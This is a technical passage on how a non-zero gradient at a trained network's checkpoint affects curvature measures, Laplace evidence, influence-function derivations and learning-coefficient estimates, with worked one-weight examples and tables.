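### Rescaling at a minimum is a different problem

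*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* is better known for an older objection to sharpness, which is that rescaling the weights can change the Hessian without changing the network's function. Many networks use rectified units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 has this effect. For example, the loss ½(ab − 1)² has a minimum at a = b = 1, where the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 and 0. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, ab is still 1, but the eigenvalues are 100.01 and 0.

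The paper proves that for a network with one hidden layer, every minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is as large as we like. In deeper networks, rescaling can enlarge many eigenvalues at once. A sharp minimum can therefore generalise exactly as well as a flat one.

This objection applies even when the gradient is exactly zero. It involves no gradient term, because rescaling is linear and its second derivatives are therefore zero. So rescaling can change the sizes of the eigenvalues at any checkpoint, but not their signs.

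Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, correct for layer rescaling by multiplying a layer's largest Hessian eigenvalue, or the sum of its eigenvalues, by the squared length of its weight vector. If the layer's weights grow by a factor of 10, its eigenvalues fall by a factor of 100 and the squared length rises by the same factor. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 in many ways, and the version of the measure that uses the sum had a correlation of 0.91 with generalisation error. When they rescaled the layers by random factors between 5 and 25, their measure didn't change, but the plain Hessian measures then correlated only very weakly with generalisation error. The cancellation works at any checkpoint, whatever its gradient, but only for this kind of rescaling. It doesn't remove the term that appears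 when a change of coordinates is curved.

### What the Gauss–Newton matrix fixes and hides

The Hessian is the sum of the Gauss–Newton matrix G, built from the outputs' first derivatives J, and a remainder R, which contains the curvature of the network function. This split shows where the gradient term goes. Leaving weight penalties aside, new coordinates replace J with JA, and the two parts become

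G_φ = AᵀGA

R_φ = AᵀRA + Σₖ gₖ∇²wₖ

So under a change of coordinates, G transforms at every checkpoint by the rule that the full Hessian follows only at a stationary point. R contains the whole gradient term and, for the usual losses, is the only part that can be negative. In the example, the model's output is w and its target is 1. In the w coordinate, G is 1 and R is 0. In the φ coordinate, at w = 0.25, G is 0.0625 and R is −0.1875.

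If G replaces H, the sign therefore no longer depends on the coordinates. Kristiadi and colleagues show that the same holds for a family of matrices that includes the Fisher information matrix. The Fisher matrix averages the products of log-probability gradients over labels drawn from the model's own predictions, and it equals G for the usual squared-error and cross-entropy losses. Standard differentiation software transforms both matrices correctly without extra code, and multiplying either by a vector takes about as much computation as a few gradient evaluations.

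The approximations used in large networks weaken this advantage. A diagonal approximation transforms correctly only if the new coordinates change each weight separately. Even then, damping generally breaks the transformation rule. With damping of 0.1 at w = 0.25, the damped curvature in w is 1.1, which transforms to about 0.069 in φ. Adding the same damping in φ gives 0.1625.

A more serious drawback of G is that it hides negative curvature, which would show that a checkpoint is not a minimum. At w = 0.5 in the toy network, the Hessian is negative, but G is 0.5 and looks unremarkable. At the maximum, w = 0, G is zero, as it would be on a flat valley floor. A reader who sees only the spectrum of G can't tell a minimum from a saddle or a slope, and needs the gradient norm as well.

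Combining a Fisher matrix with the full Hessian reintroduces the gradient term. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, define sharpness as the trace of F⁻¹H, where F is the Fisher matrix. Their proof that this trace doesn't depend on the coordinates assumes the weights are at a minimum, where the gradient term is zero. It therefore doesn't cover the measurements they take every five epochs during training. In the one-weight example, F⁻¹H is 1 in both coordinates at the minimum, but at w = 0.25 it is 1 in w and −2 in φ. Ahmed and colleagues do warn that their diagonal estimate of F is only approximately invariant, but that is a separate source of error.

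### The covariant Hessian

One can also keep the full Hessian and subtract the part that depends on the coordinates. This requires a metric, a positive-definite matrix M(w) that gives a small displacement x the squared length x·Mx. People who compute ordinary Hessians usually assume implicitly that M is the identity. In new coordinates the same metric becomes AᵀMA, which is generally not the identity.

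Kristiadi and colleagues use the covariant Hessian from Riemannian geometry, whose entries are

Hᶜᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ − Σₖ Γᵏᵢⱼgₖ

The numbers Γᵏᵢⱼ, called Christoffel symbols, describe how the metric changes from point to point:

Γᵏᵢⱼ = ½ Σₘ (M⁻¹)ₖₘ(∂ᵢMₘⱼ + ∂ⱼMₘᵢ − ∂ₘMᵢⱼ)

When the coordinates change, Γ gains a term that cancels the gradient term in the ordinary Hessian. The covariant Hessian therefore becomes AᵀHᶜA at every point. Multiplying it by M⁻¹ gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, trace and determinant are the same in all coordinates.

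Suppose the metric is M = 1 in w. A small change dφ moves w by w·dφ, so the metric in φ is w², or e^(2φ). The formula then gives Γ = ½ · e^(−2φ) · 2e^(2φ) = 1. The covariant second derivative is (2w² − w) − (w − 1)w = w², and dividing it by the metric gives 1, the same value as in w.

| At w = 0.25 | In w | In φ = log w |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.75 | −0.1875 |
| Hessian | 1 | −0.125 |
| Gauss–Newton matrix | 1 | 0.0625 |
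| Covariant Hessian | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Covariant Hessian divided by the metric | 1 | 1 |

Once the metric is fixed, the curvature is the same in any coordinates, but away from a stationary point its sign can depend on the metric. If M were 1 in φ instead, the last row would be −0.125 in both columns. Kristiadi and colleagues prove invariance for every metric and don't single out one as correct, but they suggest that the optimiser implies a choice. Plain gradient descent implies the identity, and Adam implies a metric built from its running average of squared gradients.

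The amount of computation also depends on the metric M. If M is constant in the original weights, Γ is zero and the ordinary Hessian needs no correction in those weights. If M varies, a direct calculation involves d³ Christoffel symbols and the inverse of M. The Fisher matrix often has no inverse because large networks have many flat directions. Differentiation software doesn't compute the correction automatically.

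Some varying metrics require little computation. *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) uses M = I + ggᵀ, which measures distance along the loss surface rather than along the weight space beneath it. The Christoffel symbols of this metric are gₖHᵢⱼ/(1 + |g|²). Substituting them into the formula gives Hᶜ = H/(1 + |g|²), so the correction in the original weights is a division by 1 + |g|².

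The same issue arises when researchers remove rescaling and other symmetries by treating each set of equivalent weights as one point. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) derives the Hessian on the resulting space. This Hessian also contains a Christoffel correction, so fixing the symmetry and then taking ordinary second derivatives is generally not enough to compute it.

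### The term missing from the Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation integrates exp(−nL) over the weights, where L includes the prior. Keeping the gradient in the second-order expansion adds n g·x to the exponent's quadratic term. Completing the square gives

n(g·x + ½x·Hx) = ½(x + H⁻¹g)·nH(x + H⁻¹g) − (n/2)g·H⁻¹g

If H is positive definite, this is still a Gaussian. Its covariance is (nH)⁻¹, as before, but its centre moves from the checkpoint to x = −H⁻¹g, which is one Newton step away. The log evidence becomes

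log p(data) ≈ −nL(w) + (n/2)g·H⁻¹g + (d/2)log 2π − ½ log det(nH)

The standard formula omits the second term, which is ½g·H⁻¹g when g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the total nL rather than the average L. If the total gradient is 2 and the total curvature is 1, the centre moves by two standard deviations and the log evidence rises by 2 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which multiplies the evidence by about 7.4.

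Both g and H must include the prior. If g were the gradient of the data loss alone, it would add a term at a minimum of the penalised loss, where there should be none.

The missing term is n times the amount by which the loss exceeds the quadratic's minimum, so a small gradient can matter when there are many examples. If n is 50,000 and the gradient is 0.01 along a direction with curvature 0.1, the excess loss is only 0.0005 per example, but the missing term is 25 nats and the checkpoint lies about seven standard deviations from the Gaussian's centre.

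*Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) drops the gradient on the assumption that the weights are "sufficiently close to a stationary point". For the evidence, this assumption can be checked by measuring (n/2)g·H⁻¹g, which the derivation shows should be well below 1.

For a positive-definite H the missing term can't be negative, so the standard formula never overestimates the quadratic's evidence. *Online Laplace Model Selection Revisited* uses this fact to reinterpret the formula for networks trained with squared error. With the Gauss–Newton matrix in place of H, the corrected formula gives the exact evidence of the linearised model, and the standard formula gives a lower bound on it. The bound comes from a Gaussian with the correct covariance but the wrong centre, and it is exact when the gradient is zero.

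If H has a negative eigenvalue, the integral is infinite and the Newton step goes uphill along the corresponding eigenvector. Even where the Hessian is positive, the quadratic approximation can be inaccurate. In the toy network at w = 0.8, without a prior, using the Hessian gives a new centre of 1.113 and a predicted fall in loss of 0.0451, which is more than the entire loss of 0.0324. Using the Gauss–Newton matrix gives a centre of 1.025 and a predicted fall of exactly 0.0324, because the linearised output reaches the target there. The true loss at 1.025 is about 0.0006.

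The gradient term changes the centre and the evidence, but not the covariance. The linearised Laplace method normally keeps the network's own output as its prediction, so for a fixed prior strength its error bars are the same with or without the gradient term. A non-zero gradient affects the error bars only when the user chooses the prior strength by maximising the evidence.

### Refitting the linearised model

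Antorán and colleagues correct the evidence without retraining the network. They keep the derivatives J from the checkpoint w and treat them as fixed features, like the inputs to a linear regression. The linearised model with weights v has outputs

f(w) + J(v − w)

These outputs are linear in v, so the usual losses are convex in v. Adding a prior penalty of ½α|v|² to the total loss ensures that it has exactly one minimum, v\*. If the network's gradient at the checkpoint is non-zero, v\* differs from w.

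For fixed v, the part of the log evidence that depends on the prior strength α is

−½[α|v|² + log det(I + nG/α)]

where G is the data's Gauss–Newton matrix without the prior. The standard method uses v = w in this formula, and the corrected method uses v = v\*. Because v\* itself depends on α, the calculation alternates between two steps. It fits the linear model for the current α, then finds the α that maximises the expression for the new v\*, until neither changes. David MacKay's original method from 1992 also alternated, but it retrained the network itself each time. As Antorán Cabiscol (2024) explains in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, refitting only the linear model makes the procedure usable with networks that are too expensive to retrain.

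The length of v matters because it largely sets the prior strength. Setting the derivative of the expression to zero gives

α|v|² = Σᵢ nγᵢ/(nγᵢ + α)

where the γᵢ are the eigenvalues of G. The right-hand side is roughly the number of directions that the data determine better than the prior does. Suppose that the checkpoint's weight vector is three times as long as v\* and that this number is about the same for both. Using the checkpoint then makes α nine times too small. Along directions that the data barely determine, the posterior variance is about 1/α, so the standard deviation is three times too large.

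Antorán Cabiscol shows the effect in a small regression problem, where the uncorrected method gives error bars wider than the overall spread of the targets. In a small image classifier, the refitted weights are closer to zero than the network's own weights, so the prior is stronger and the error bars are narrower.

For squared error, the linearised loss is quadratic and one Gauss–Newton step reaches v\*. For cross-entropy, one step may not be enough. For example, a single output a that should be positive might have loss log(1 + e^(−a)) + 0.05a². At a = −4 the model is confidently wrong and the loss has little curvature, so one step overshoots the minimum at about 1.6 and lands at about 7.7. The method therefore solves the convex problem instead of adding the missing term once.

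As a shortcut, Antorán and colleagues compute G at the checkpoint and don't update it as v changes. For squared error this makes no difference. For other losses, Antorán Cabiscol argues that G depends on v only through the linear model's predictions, which should change little if the network already fits its data well.

The chosen α then goes into the error bars. The variance of the output at an input with derivatives J_x is

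J_x(nG + αI)⁻¹J_xᵀ

The error bar is still centred on the network's own prediction. The refitted linear model could also supply a prediction, but Antorán Cabiscol found that this took extra computation for little or no benefit. If the network's last layer is linear, the network's output is a linear combination of the features in J, so the linear model can represent it. This supports interpreting the error bars as uncertainty about the network's output.

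Normalisation layers need a second correction. With weight decay, a normalised network's loss has no minimum, but the refitted linear model's loss still has one. However, the overall scale of the normalised weights is arbitrary. Multiplying them by k divides their entries in J by k, multiplies their refitted values by k, and divides their best prior strength α by k². These changes cancel if the normalised weights have their own α. If they share an α with other weights, the error bars depend on k even though the network's predictions don't. Antorán and colleagues therefore recommend a separate α for each group of normalised weights.

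### What the refit leaves uncorrected

Refitting finds the right centre for the linearised model, but the network may behave quite differently there. Antorán and colleagues list the accuracy of the linearisation among the assumptions they don't examine.

The earlier example shows how large this error can be. The model's output is e^φ, its target is 1, and its output at the checkpoint is 0.25. Ignoring the prior, linearising in φ gives an output of 0.25 + 0.25x after a step x, which reaches the target at x = 3. The true output after that step is 0.25e³, or about 5.02, and the loss is 8.1 instead of zero. In the original coordinate w, the model is linear, so the same calculation gives the exact minimum.

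The Gauss–Newton matrix transforms correctly, but a finite step computed from it still depends on the coordinates. Kristiadi and colleagues similarly note that the discrete steps of natural gradient descent, an optimiser that uses the Fisher matrix, are invariant only to first order. A user can check for this problem by comparing the network's loss at v\* with the linearised loss.

How much the linearisation error matters depends on how the evidence is used. Antorán and colleagues argue that because the linearised model supplies the error bars, its evidence is the right one for choosing the prior strength. That argument is persuasive for error bars but weaker when the evidence is used to compare two network architectures, because this compares two linearised models whose features depend on where training stopped.

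Plain Laplace methods don't linearise the network, so they have no convex problem to use instead. They sample weights from the Gaussian and run the network with each sample. *laplax* supports both this and the linearised version. Antorán and colleagues warn that plain Laplace methods can give very biased estimates of the evidence away from a minimum.

Sampling can also fail at an exact minimum, and correcting the gradient term would not fix that failure. For the output ab at a = b = 1, the data don't constrain the direction in which a rises and b falls by the same amount. With a prior strength of 1, moving one standard deviation along that direction gives a = 1.71 and b = 0.29. The network's output drops from 1 to 0.5, while the linearised output stays at 1. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) attributes the known underfitting of plain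 Laplace methods to this kind of mismatch, in which the Gaussian spreads along straight lines but the set of weights that compute the same function is curved.

The evidence also depends on the choice of coordinates, even at a minimum, because it includes the determinant of the Hessian. Kristiadi and colleagues computed the log evidence of one trained network twice, first with its ordinary weights and then with each weight vector stored as a length and a direction. The results were −212.7 and −227.1, although the fit to the data was identical. The second version has more parameters, which accounts for part of the gap. Transforming the Hessian and the displacement together removes the discrepancy.

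Some methods update the prior strength during training, when the gradient is rarely zero. *Online Laplace Model Selection Revisited* shows that the standard and corrected formulas have the same fixed points, where the weights minimise the loss and the prior strength maximises the evidence. Before training reaches a fixed point, the corrected formula changes the prior strength more, which can make training unstable.

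## Derivations for influence functions

When a checkpoint is not a loss minimum, its non-zero gradient shifts the centre of the Gaussian in the Laplace approximation by one Newton step. The same step appears in the influence formula. Most of it is the same for every training example, so it is harmless, but the rest depends on the example, and leaving it out can reverse the sign of an influence score.

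### One Newton step after reweighting an example

Koh and Liang cover this case in an appendix on non-convergence. They give example z an extra weight ε and take one Newton step from the checkpoint w. The result is the expression from the standard derivation before g is set to zero, with ∇ℓ short for ∇ℓ(z, w):

N = −[H + ε∇²ℓ]⁻¹ [g + ε∇ℓ]

For small ε, the inverse is approximately H⁻¹ − εH⁻¹(∇²ℓ)H⁻¹. Multiplying out and dropping terms in ε² gives

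N ≈ −H⁻¹g − εH⁻¹∇ℓ + εH⁻¹(∇²ℓ)H⁻¹g

The first term is the Newton step on the unchanged data, which doesn't depend on z and so doesn't affect comparisons between examples. The second term is the influence formula. Koh and Liang drop the third term because they assume the checkpoint is close to a local minimum, where g is small. They conclude that the influence formula gives the example's contribution to the Newton step.

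The third term can be dropped only if (∇²ℓ)H⁻¹g is small compared with ∇ℓ. Making ε smaller doesn't help, because the second and third terms shrink at the same rate. A small gradient norm isn't enough either. A gradient component of 0.01 along a direction with curvature 0.001 produces a Newton step of length 10, and the example's own gradient ∇ℓ may be tiny if the network already fits that example well.

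### An example with two training targets

Consider a model with one weight w that outputs w for every input, and two training examples with targets 0 and 2. The loss on an example with target y is ½(w − y)². The average loss has gradient w − 1 and curvature 1, and its minimum is at w = 1. Removing the example with target 2 means setting ε = −½, so the influence formula predicts that w changes by ½(w − 2).

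At the minimum, the formula predicts a change of −0.5 in the weight. The true change is −1, since the best weight without target 2 is 0. The prediction has the right sign but only half the true size, because removing one of two examples is a large change to the loss.

At a checkpoint with w = 3, the formula predicts +0.5. The gradient there is 2, so the omitted term is −½ × 2 = −1. Adding it gives −0.5, the same value as at the minimum.

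The formula gives the wrong sign at w = 3 because the checkpoint and the minimum are on opposite sides of target 2. Reducing the loss on target 2 requires increasing w from the minimum but decreasing it from the checkpoint, and the formula uses this loss's gradient only at the checkpoint.

The formula gives +0.5 at the minimum and +1.5 at the checkpoint for removing target 0. The omitted term is again −1, because both losses have the same second derivative. The signed ranking of the two examples is therefore the same at both points, but their ranking by absolute size changes. They tie at the minimum, while target 0 scores three times as high as the other example at the checkpoint.

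The signed ranking can also fail when the second derivatives differ. Suppose the model's output is wx for input x. One example has input 1 and target 0, and the other has input 2 and target 2.5. The minimum is still at w = 1, but the second derivatives of the two losses are now 1 and 4.

| Example removed | Formula at the minimum, w = 1 | Formula at the checkpoint, w = 2 | Omitted term at w = 2 | Corrected change at w = 2 |
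|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, target 0 | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Input 2, target 2.5 | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

At the checkpoint, the uncorrected formula ranks the second example above the first, the opposite of their order at the minimum. In a neural network, ∇²ℓ generally differs between examples, so a ranking is reliable only if the differences in the omitted term are small compared with the gaps between scores.

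### Restoring the omitted term

The omitted term has a simple interpretation. Write s = −H⁻¹g for the Newton step on the unchanged data. The two terms that depend on the example then combine into

−εH⁻¹[∇ℓ + (∇²ℓ)s]

The bracketed term is a first-order estimate of the example's gradient at w + s, the point the Newton step reaches. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, derive a damped version of this expression without assuming that the checkpoint is stationary. They also suggest computing the gradient at w + s directly, which avoids computing a second derivative for every example. In the two-target model, the Newton step from w = 3 goes to w = 1, where the gradient of the loss on target 2 is −1. The formula then gives the correct value, −0.5.

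With the Gauss–Newton matrix, the correction takes even less computation. For a model with one output, an example's gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, multiplied by the output's derivatives with respect to the weights. The correction replaces the slope with its predicted value after the Newton step and keeps the derivatives unchanged. This requires one extra multiplication by the inverse matrix for the whole dataset and one dot product per example. Wei and colleagues omit the correction from their main experiments to match earlier methods, but they suggest it as a starting point for better methods.

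The correction assumes that the Newton step sensibly estimates where training would go. If H has negative eigenvalues, Wei and colleagues require the damping to exceed the size of the most negative one, which may be impractical. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) report in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that the damping in their ResNet experiments was about 0.0001, while the most negative eigenvalue was about −5. Damping above 5 would largely erase the effect of any smaller curvature. The Gauss–Newton matrix avoids this problem but, as with the refitted Laplace model, the linearised network may be inaccurate at the end of the step.

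### A path that keeps the gradient constant

The uncorrected formula is also an exact derivative, though not of anything that training does. Schioppa and colleagues make the implicit function theorem apply at a non-stationary checkpoint by changing the equation to be solved. They look for weights v at which the reweighted loss has the same gradient that the original loss had at the checkpoint:

∇L(v) + ε∇ℓ(z, v) = g

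The checkpoint solves this equation at ε = 0 for any g. If H is invertible, the theorem gives a unique path of solutions near the checkpoint, and its derivative at ε = 0 is −H⁻¹∇ℓ. When g is zero, the path follows a stationary point, as in the usual derivation.

In the two-target model, the slope at w = 3 is 2, and target 2 contributes 0.5 of it. Removing that target leaves a slope of 1.5, so w has to increase to bring the slope back to 2, which is why the formula's sign is positive. But training lowers the loss and doesn't try to keep the slope at 2. The theorem therefore shows that the formula is well defined at a non-stationary checkpoint, but not that it predicts the effect of removing an example from training.

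Subtracting the linear function g·v from the loss also gives the same path. This makes the checkpoint stationary without changing the Hessian. The next derivation makes a similar subtraction in the network's outputs instead of its weights.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues replace the training loss with a loss that the checkpoint already minimises. They build it from Bregman divergences. A Bregman divergence measures how far a convex function rises above its tangent at a chosen point. Write ℓᵢ(f) for the loss on training example i as a function of the network's output f, and fᵢ for the checkpoint's output on that example. The divergence is

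Dᵢ(f) = ℓᵢ(f) − ℓᵢ(fᵢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(fᵢ)·(f − fᵢ)

The usual losses are convex in the output, so Dᵢ is never negative, and it is zero when f = fᵢ. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the weights v that minimise

average of Dᵢ(f(v, xᵢ)) + εℓ(z, v) + (λ/2)|v − w|²

where f(v, xᵢ) is the network's output on input xᵢ with weights v. The first term penalises changes to the checkpoint's predictions on the training data. The second changes the weight of example z, with ε = −1/n for removal. The third is the damping penalty.

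At ε = 0, both penalties are zero at the checkpoint and neither can be negative, so the checkpoint is a global minimum of this objective. It is the only one if λ > 0. This holds however far the checkpoint is from a minimum of the real training loss.

The objective's Hessian at the checkpoint also has a simple form. Subtracting the tangent makes each output gradient ∂ℓ/∂f zero at the checkpoint, which removes the part of the Hessian that the Gauss–Newton matrix G leaves out. What remains is exactly G, and the damping penalty adds λI. Since G + λI is always invertible, the implicit function theorem applies and gives, to first order in ε,

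Δ ≈ −ε(G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ(z, w)

This is the damped Gauss–Newton influence formula. *Steering by Influence* therefore describes it as exact for the PBRF. The formula is exact for the derivative at ε = 0, but removing an example changes its weight by a finite amount, and the true PBRF may then differ from the linear prediction.

Bae and colleagues reach the formula by a slightly different route. They replace the network with its linearised model, each Dᵢ with its second-order expansion, and the loss on z with its tangent. Writing x = v − w and dropping constants, the objective becomes

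½x·(G + λI)x + ε∇ℓ·x

Setting its gradient to zero gives the influence formula for every ε. (The expansion printed in their paper lacks the factor ½, but their final formula is correct.)

*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) improves this approximation for groups of examples by adding the curvature of the removed examples' losses. Approximating the PBRF more accurately in this way doesn't restore the term missing from the Newton step, although that term also involves an example's curvature. In the Newton step, the curvature multiplies H⁻¹g and produces a change of order ε. The PBRF objective has zero gradient at the checkpoint, so there the curvature first matters at order ε².

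### Training on the checkpoint's own predictions

For squared error, the divergence simplifies to ½(f − fᵢ)², which is the squared error with the checkpoint's prediction in place of the real target. For cross-entropy, the divergence equals the cross-entropy loss with the checkpoint's predicted probabilities as labels, minus a constant. Bae and colleagues call these predictions soft targets.

Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.7. Ordinary training pushes that probability towards 1, whereas the Bregman term is lowest at 0.7. With these two losses, the training set's real labels therefore don't affect the first term of the PBRF objective, and the only real label left in the objective is that of the example being reweighted.

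In the two-target model at w = 3, both soft targets are 3. Without damping, removing target 2 means minimising

½(v − 3)² − ¼(v − 2)²

The minimum is at v = 4, a change of +1. The influence formula's +0.5 is the first-order approximation to this change. The PBRF change therefore has the same sign as the change given by the uncorrected formula, and the opposite sign to the change from retraining without target 2.

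### The dispute over what to estimate

Bae and colleagues explain the difference between leave-one-out retraining and the influence formula as the result of five changes:

- The comparison run starts from the checkpoint instead of the initial weights.
- Damping adds a penalty for moving away from the checkpoint.
- Bregman divergences replace the training loss.
- A linear approximation replaces the PBRF.
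- An iterative algorithm only approximately multiplies by the inverse matrix.

They call the effects of the first three changes "gaps" and those of the last two "errors", because only the first three change what the formula is supposed to estimate. In their experiments, the gaps were much larger than the errors. They conclude that influence functions estimate the PBRF accurately, and that researchers had been comparing them with the wrong quantity.

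Bae and colleagues justify the third change by arguing that retraining an unfinished network moves the weights both because an example is missing and because training has continued. They call the second effect "simply a nuisance", and add that common uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't depend on matching retraining exactly.

Other researchers have adopted this view. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) builds on the PBRF partly because trained weights have usually not converged. Choi and colleagues test their estimates against the PBRF rather than against retraining. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents the PBRF as a way to formulate influence functions without unrealistic assumptions. An earlier survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), is more reserved and attributes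 to Bae and colleagues the claim that earlier researchers asked the "wrong question".

Wei and colleagues object that the PBRF uses a non-standard objective chosen to be closer to influence functions. A good match between influence functions and the PBRF shows that the linear approximation is accurate, but is not evidence that the formula predicts what ordinary training would do. They propose a different standard, called further training, which starts two runs from the checkpoint, one with all the data and one without the example, and takes the difference between their results. They average over many random batch orders to remove the noise. Bae and colleagues discuss a version without the averaging in an appendix.

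The two-target model shows how much depends on the choice. All the values below are for the checkpoint at w = 3, without damping.

| Estimate of the change in w | Removing target 2 | Removing target 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence formula | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| PBRF | +1 | +3 |
| Influence formula with the omitted term | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Difference between two runs trained to convergence | −1 | +1 |

If training continues from w = 3 without target 2, the weight falls by 3, to w = 0. If it continues with both targets, the weight falls by 2, to w = 1. The nuisance argument is a good reason to discard the fall of 2, because removing an example doesn't cause it. But further training also discards it, by subtracting the second run's result from the first's, and gives −1 where the PBRF gives +1. So the argument alone is not a reason to prefer the PBRF.

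With further training, the answer depends on how long the two runs last. Suppose both runs take very small gradient steps from w = 3. At first, target 2 pulls the weight down, so the run without it falls more slowly and its weight is higher. The difference peaks at +0.125, returns to zero when both weights reach 1.5, and ends at −1. The uncorrected formula therefore has the right sign only for a short continuation. Wei and colleagues list the right amount of further training as an open question. The PBRF avoids this choice, but the user still has to choose the damping.

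Schioppa and colleagues also limit the formula to short continuations, but for a different reason. They prove an upper bound on the distance between a run on the original loss and a run on the reweighted loss. The bound is proportional to ε and grows exponentially with the sum of the step sizes. For a fixed number of steps, the final weights have a derivative with respect to ε, but after a long run, ε may need to be far smaller than 1/n for the linear approximation to be accurate. They conclude that influence functions can predict at most the effect of a limited amount of fine-tuning, and should not be judged by retraining from scratch.

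Mlodozeniec and colleagues defend retraining as the standard but argue that a single retrained network is a poor test. Two runs on the same data can produce different networks, and removing one example from a large dataset only slightly changes the distribution of possible networks. A low correlation with leave-one-out results may therefore reflect noise in training rather than a fault in the formula. They prove that, under certain conditions, unrolling (differentiating through the training steps) eventually gives the influence formula plus a component along flat directions. Their proof requires the weights to converge to a minimum, so it doesn't apply to a checkpoint saved well before that.

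*Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) shows that removing an example and changing its target have different effects, even at a stationary point. For squared error and logistic loss, removing an example has the same first-order effect as changing its target to the model's current prediction. An example that the model already fits well therefore has an influence score near zero, even if changing its target would alter the model considerably. In three tests on small networks, the influence formula had a negative R² for the effects of changed targets, meaning that it predicted them less accurately than a constant would. A formula designed for changes of target reached an R² of at least 0.99.

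Their result gives another explanation for the wrong sign at w = 3. The model predicts 3 there, and changing the target from 2 to 3 would move the minimum from w = 1 to w = 1.5, which is the +0.5 given by the formula. But if training continued, the prediction would fall to 1, and changing the target from 2 to 1 would lower the minimum by 0.5. Geertsema and Geertsema assume a stationary point, where the current prediction and the prediction after further training are the same.

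The PBRF is a reasonable choice for finding examples whose removal would change the checkpoint while leaving its other predictions mostly intact. It is a poor basis for claiming that a network would not have learned some behaviour without a particular document, because that claim is about a different training run. A user who has only the checkpoint and the training data can at least compute the scores with and without the Newton-step correction. If the correction changes the order of the top examples or the signs of their scores, the result depends on whether the user wants the effect on the current checkpoint or an estimate of the effect after further training.

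## Derivations for the learning coefficient and other sampled estimates

The influence formula and the Laplace approximation are computed from derivatives at the checkpoint, so ignoring the gradient leaves out an identifiable term. Local learning coefficient (LLC) estimates instead come from sampling weights around the checkpoint. The sampler follows the gradient even if the derivation assumes it is zero, so on a slope it drifts toward lower loss. This drift can make the estimate negative, or lower it while leaving it positive, which is harder to notice.

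### Why the definition fails on a slope

The LLC is a volume exponent, and Lau and colleagues define it only at a local minimum. Where the gradient is non-zero, the same definition gives an exponent that carries no information, because it is the same at every such checkpoint. The whole downhill side counts as low-loss at every tolerance, so the exponent is 0. If we count only weights whose loss is within the tolerance in either direction, they form a thin slab whose thickness is proportional to the tolerance, and the exponent is 1.

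Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC, unlike the Hessian's eigenvalues, stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. But wherever the gradient is non-zero, some such change makes the loss exactly linear nearby, so no local definition of the LLC that keeps this invariance can distinguish one sloped checkpoint from another. An informative number at such a checkpoint must therefore depend on the choice of coordinates or on how far the measurement reaches, and the LLC estimator depends on both.

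### The estimate on a pure slope

Cai works out what the estimator returns when the loss is a plain slope. Let t now stand for the inverse temperature nβ, and h for the localisation radius 1/√γ, which is roughly how far the pull towards the checkpoint lets the sampler stray. The sampler's displacements x then have a density proportional to

exp(−tL(w + x) − |x|²/(2h²))

and the estimate is t times the difference between the average sampled loss and the checkpoint's loss.

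Suppose that L(w + x) = L(w) + g·x. Completing the square in the exponent gives

−t g·x − |x|²/(2h²) = −|x + th²g|²/(2h²) + ½t²h²|g|²

The last term doesn't depend on x, so the samples follow a Gaussian with standard deviation h in every direction, centred at −th²g. Their average loss is lower than the checkpoint's by th²|g|², and the estimate is

−t²h²|g|²

A linear loss has no basin and no curvature, so this estimate measures only how far downhill the sampler moved. Doubling the radius quadruples the estimate.

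### Slope and curvature together

If the loss is quadratic, each eigenvector of the Hessian contributes separately to the estimate. Along one of them, let H be the curvature, g the gradient's component, and a = tH + 1/h². If a is positive, the samples have variance 1/a and mean −tg/a. Substituting these into the loss and multiplying by t gives

tH/(2a) − t²g²(tH/2 + 1/h²)/a²

The first term is the usual contribution at a minimum and lies between 0 and ½. The second term comes from the slope and lowers the estimate whenever H is positive. When H is zero, the expression reduces to the result for a pure slope.

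If H = 1, g = 0.5, t = 100 and h = 0.1, then a = 200. The curvature term is 0.25 and the slope term is −9.375, so the estimate is −9.125. With no gradient, it would be 0.25. Removing the pull towards the checkpoint as well would give 0.5, the true LLC of a quadratic with one weight.

As the pull weakens, the slope term approaches −tg²/(2H), which is −t times the amount by which the checkpoint's loss exceeds the minimum. With 50,000 training examples and β = 1/log n, t is about 4,600, so the slope term can lower the estimate by up to 4.6 when the checkpoint's loss is 0.001 above the minimum.

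The estimate is a sum over directions, so a slope does not always make the total negative. Suppose the network in the worked case has another 100 directions with the same curvature and no gradient. They contribute 25, and the total is 15.875, which looks plausible but would be 25.25 without the slope. An LLC estimate that rises during training may therefore reflect a shrinking slope as well as a change in the basin. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* urges caution about its small early estimates for this reason.

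The same paper gives an example of how t affects the estimate's sign. Its loss is a squared error divided by 2σ², where the user chooses the noise level σ. Reducing σ from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the loss by 10,000, which affects the sampler just as multiplying t by 10,000 would. The curvature term can't exceed ½ per direction, but the slope term keeps growing with t. As this would predict, estimates at σ = 0.01 were often negative. The main experiments use σ = 1.

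### Other sources of negative estimates

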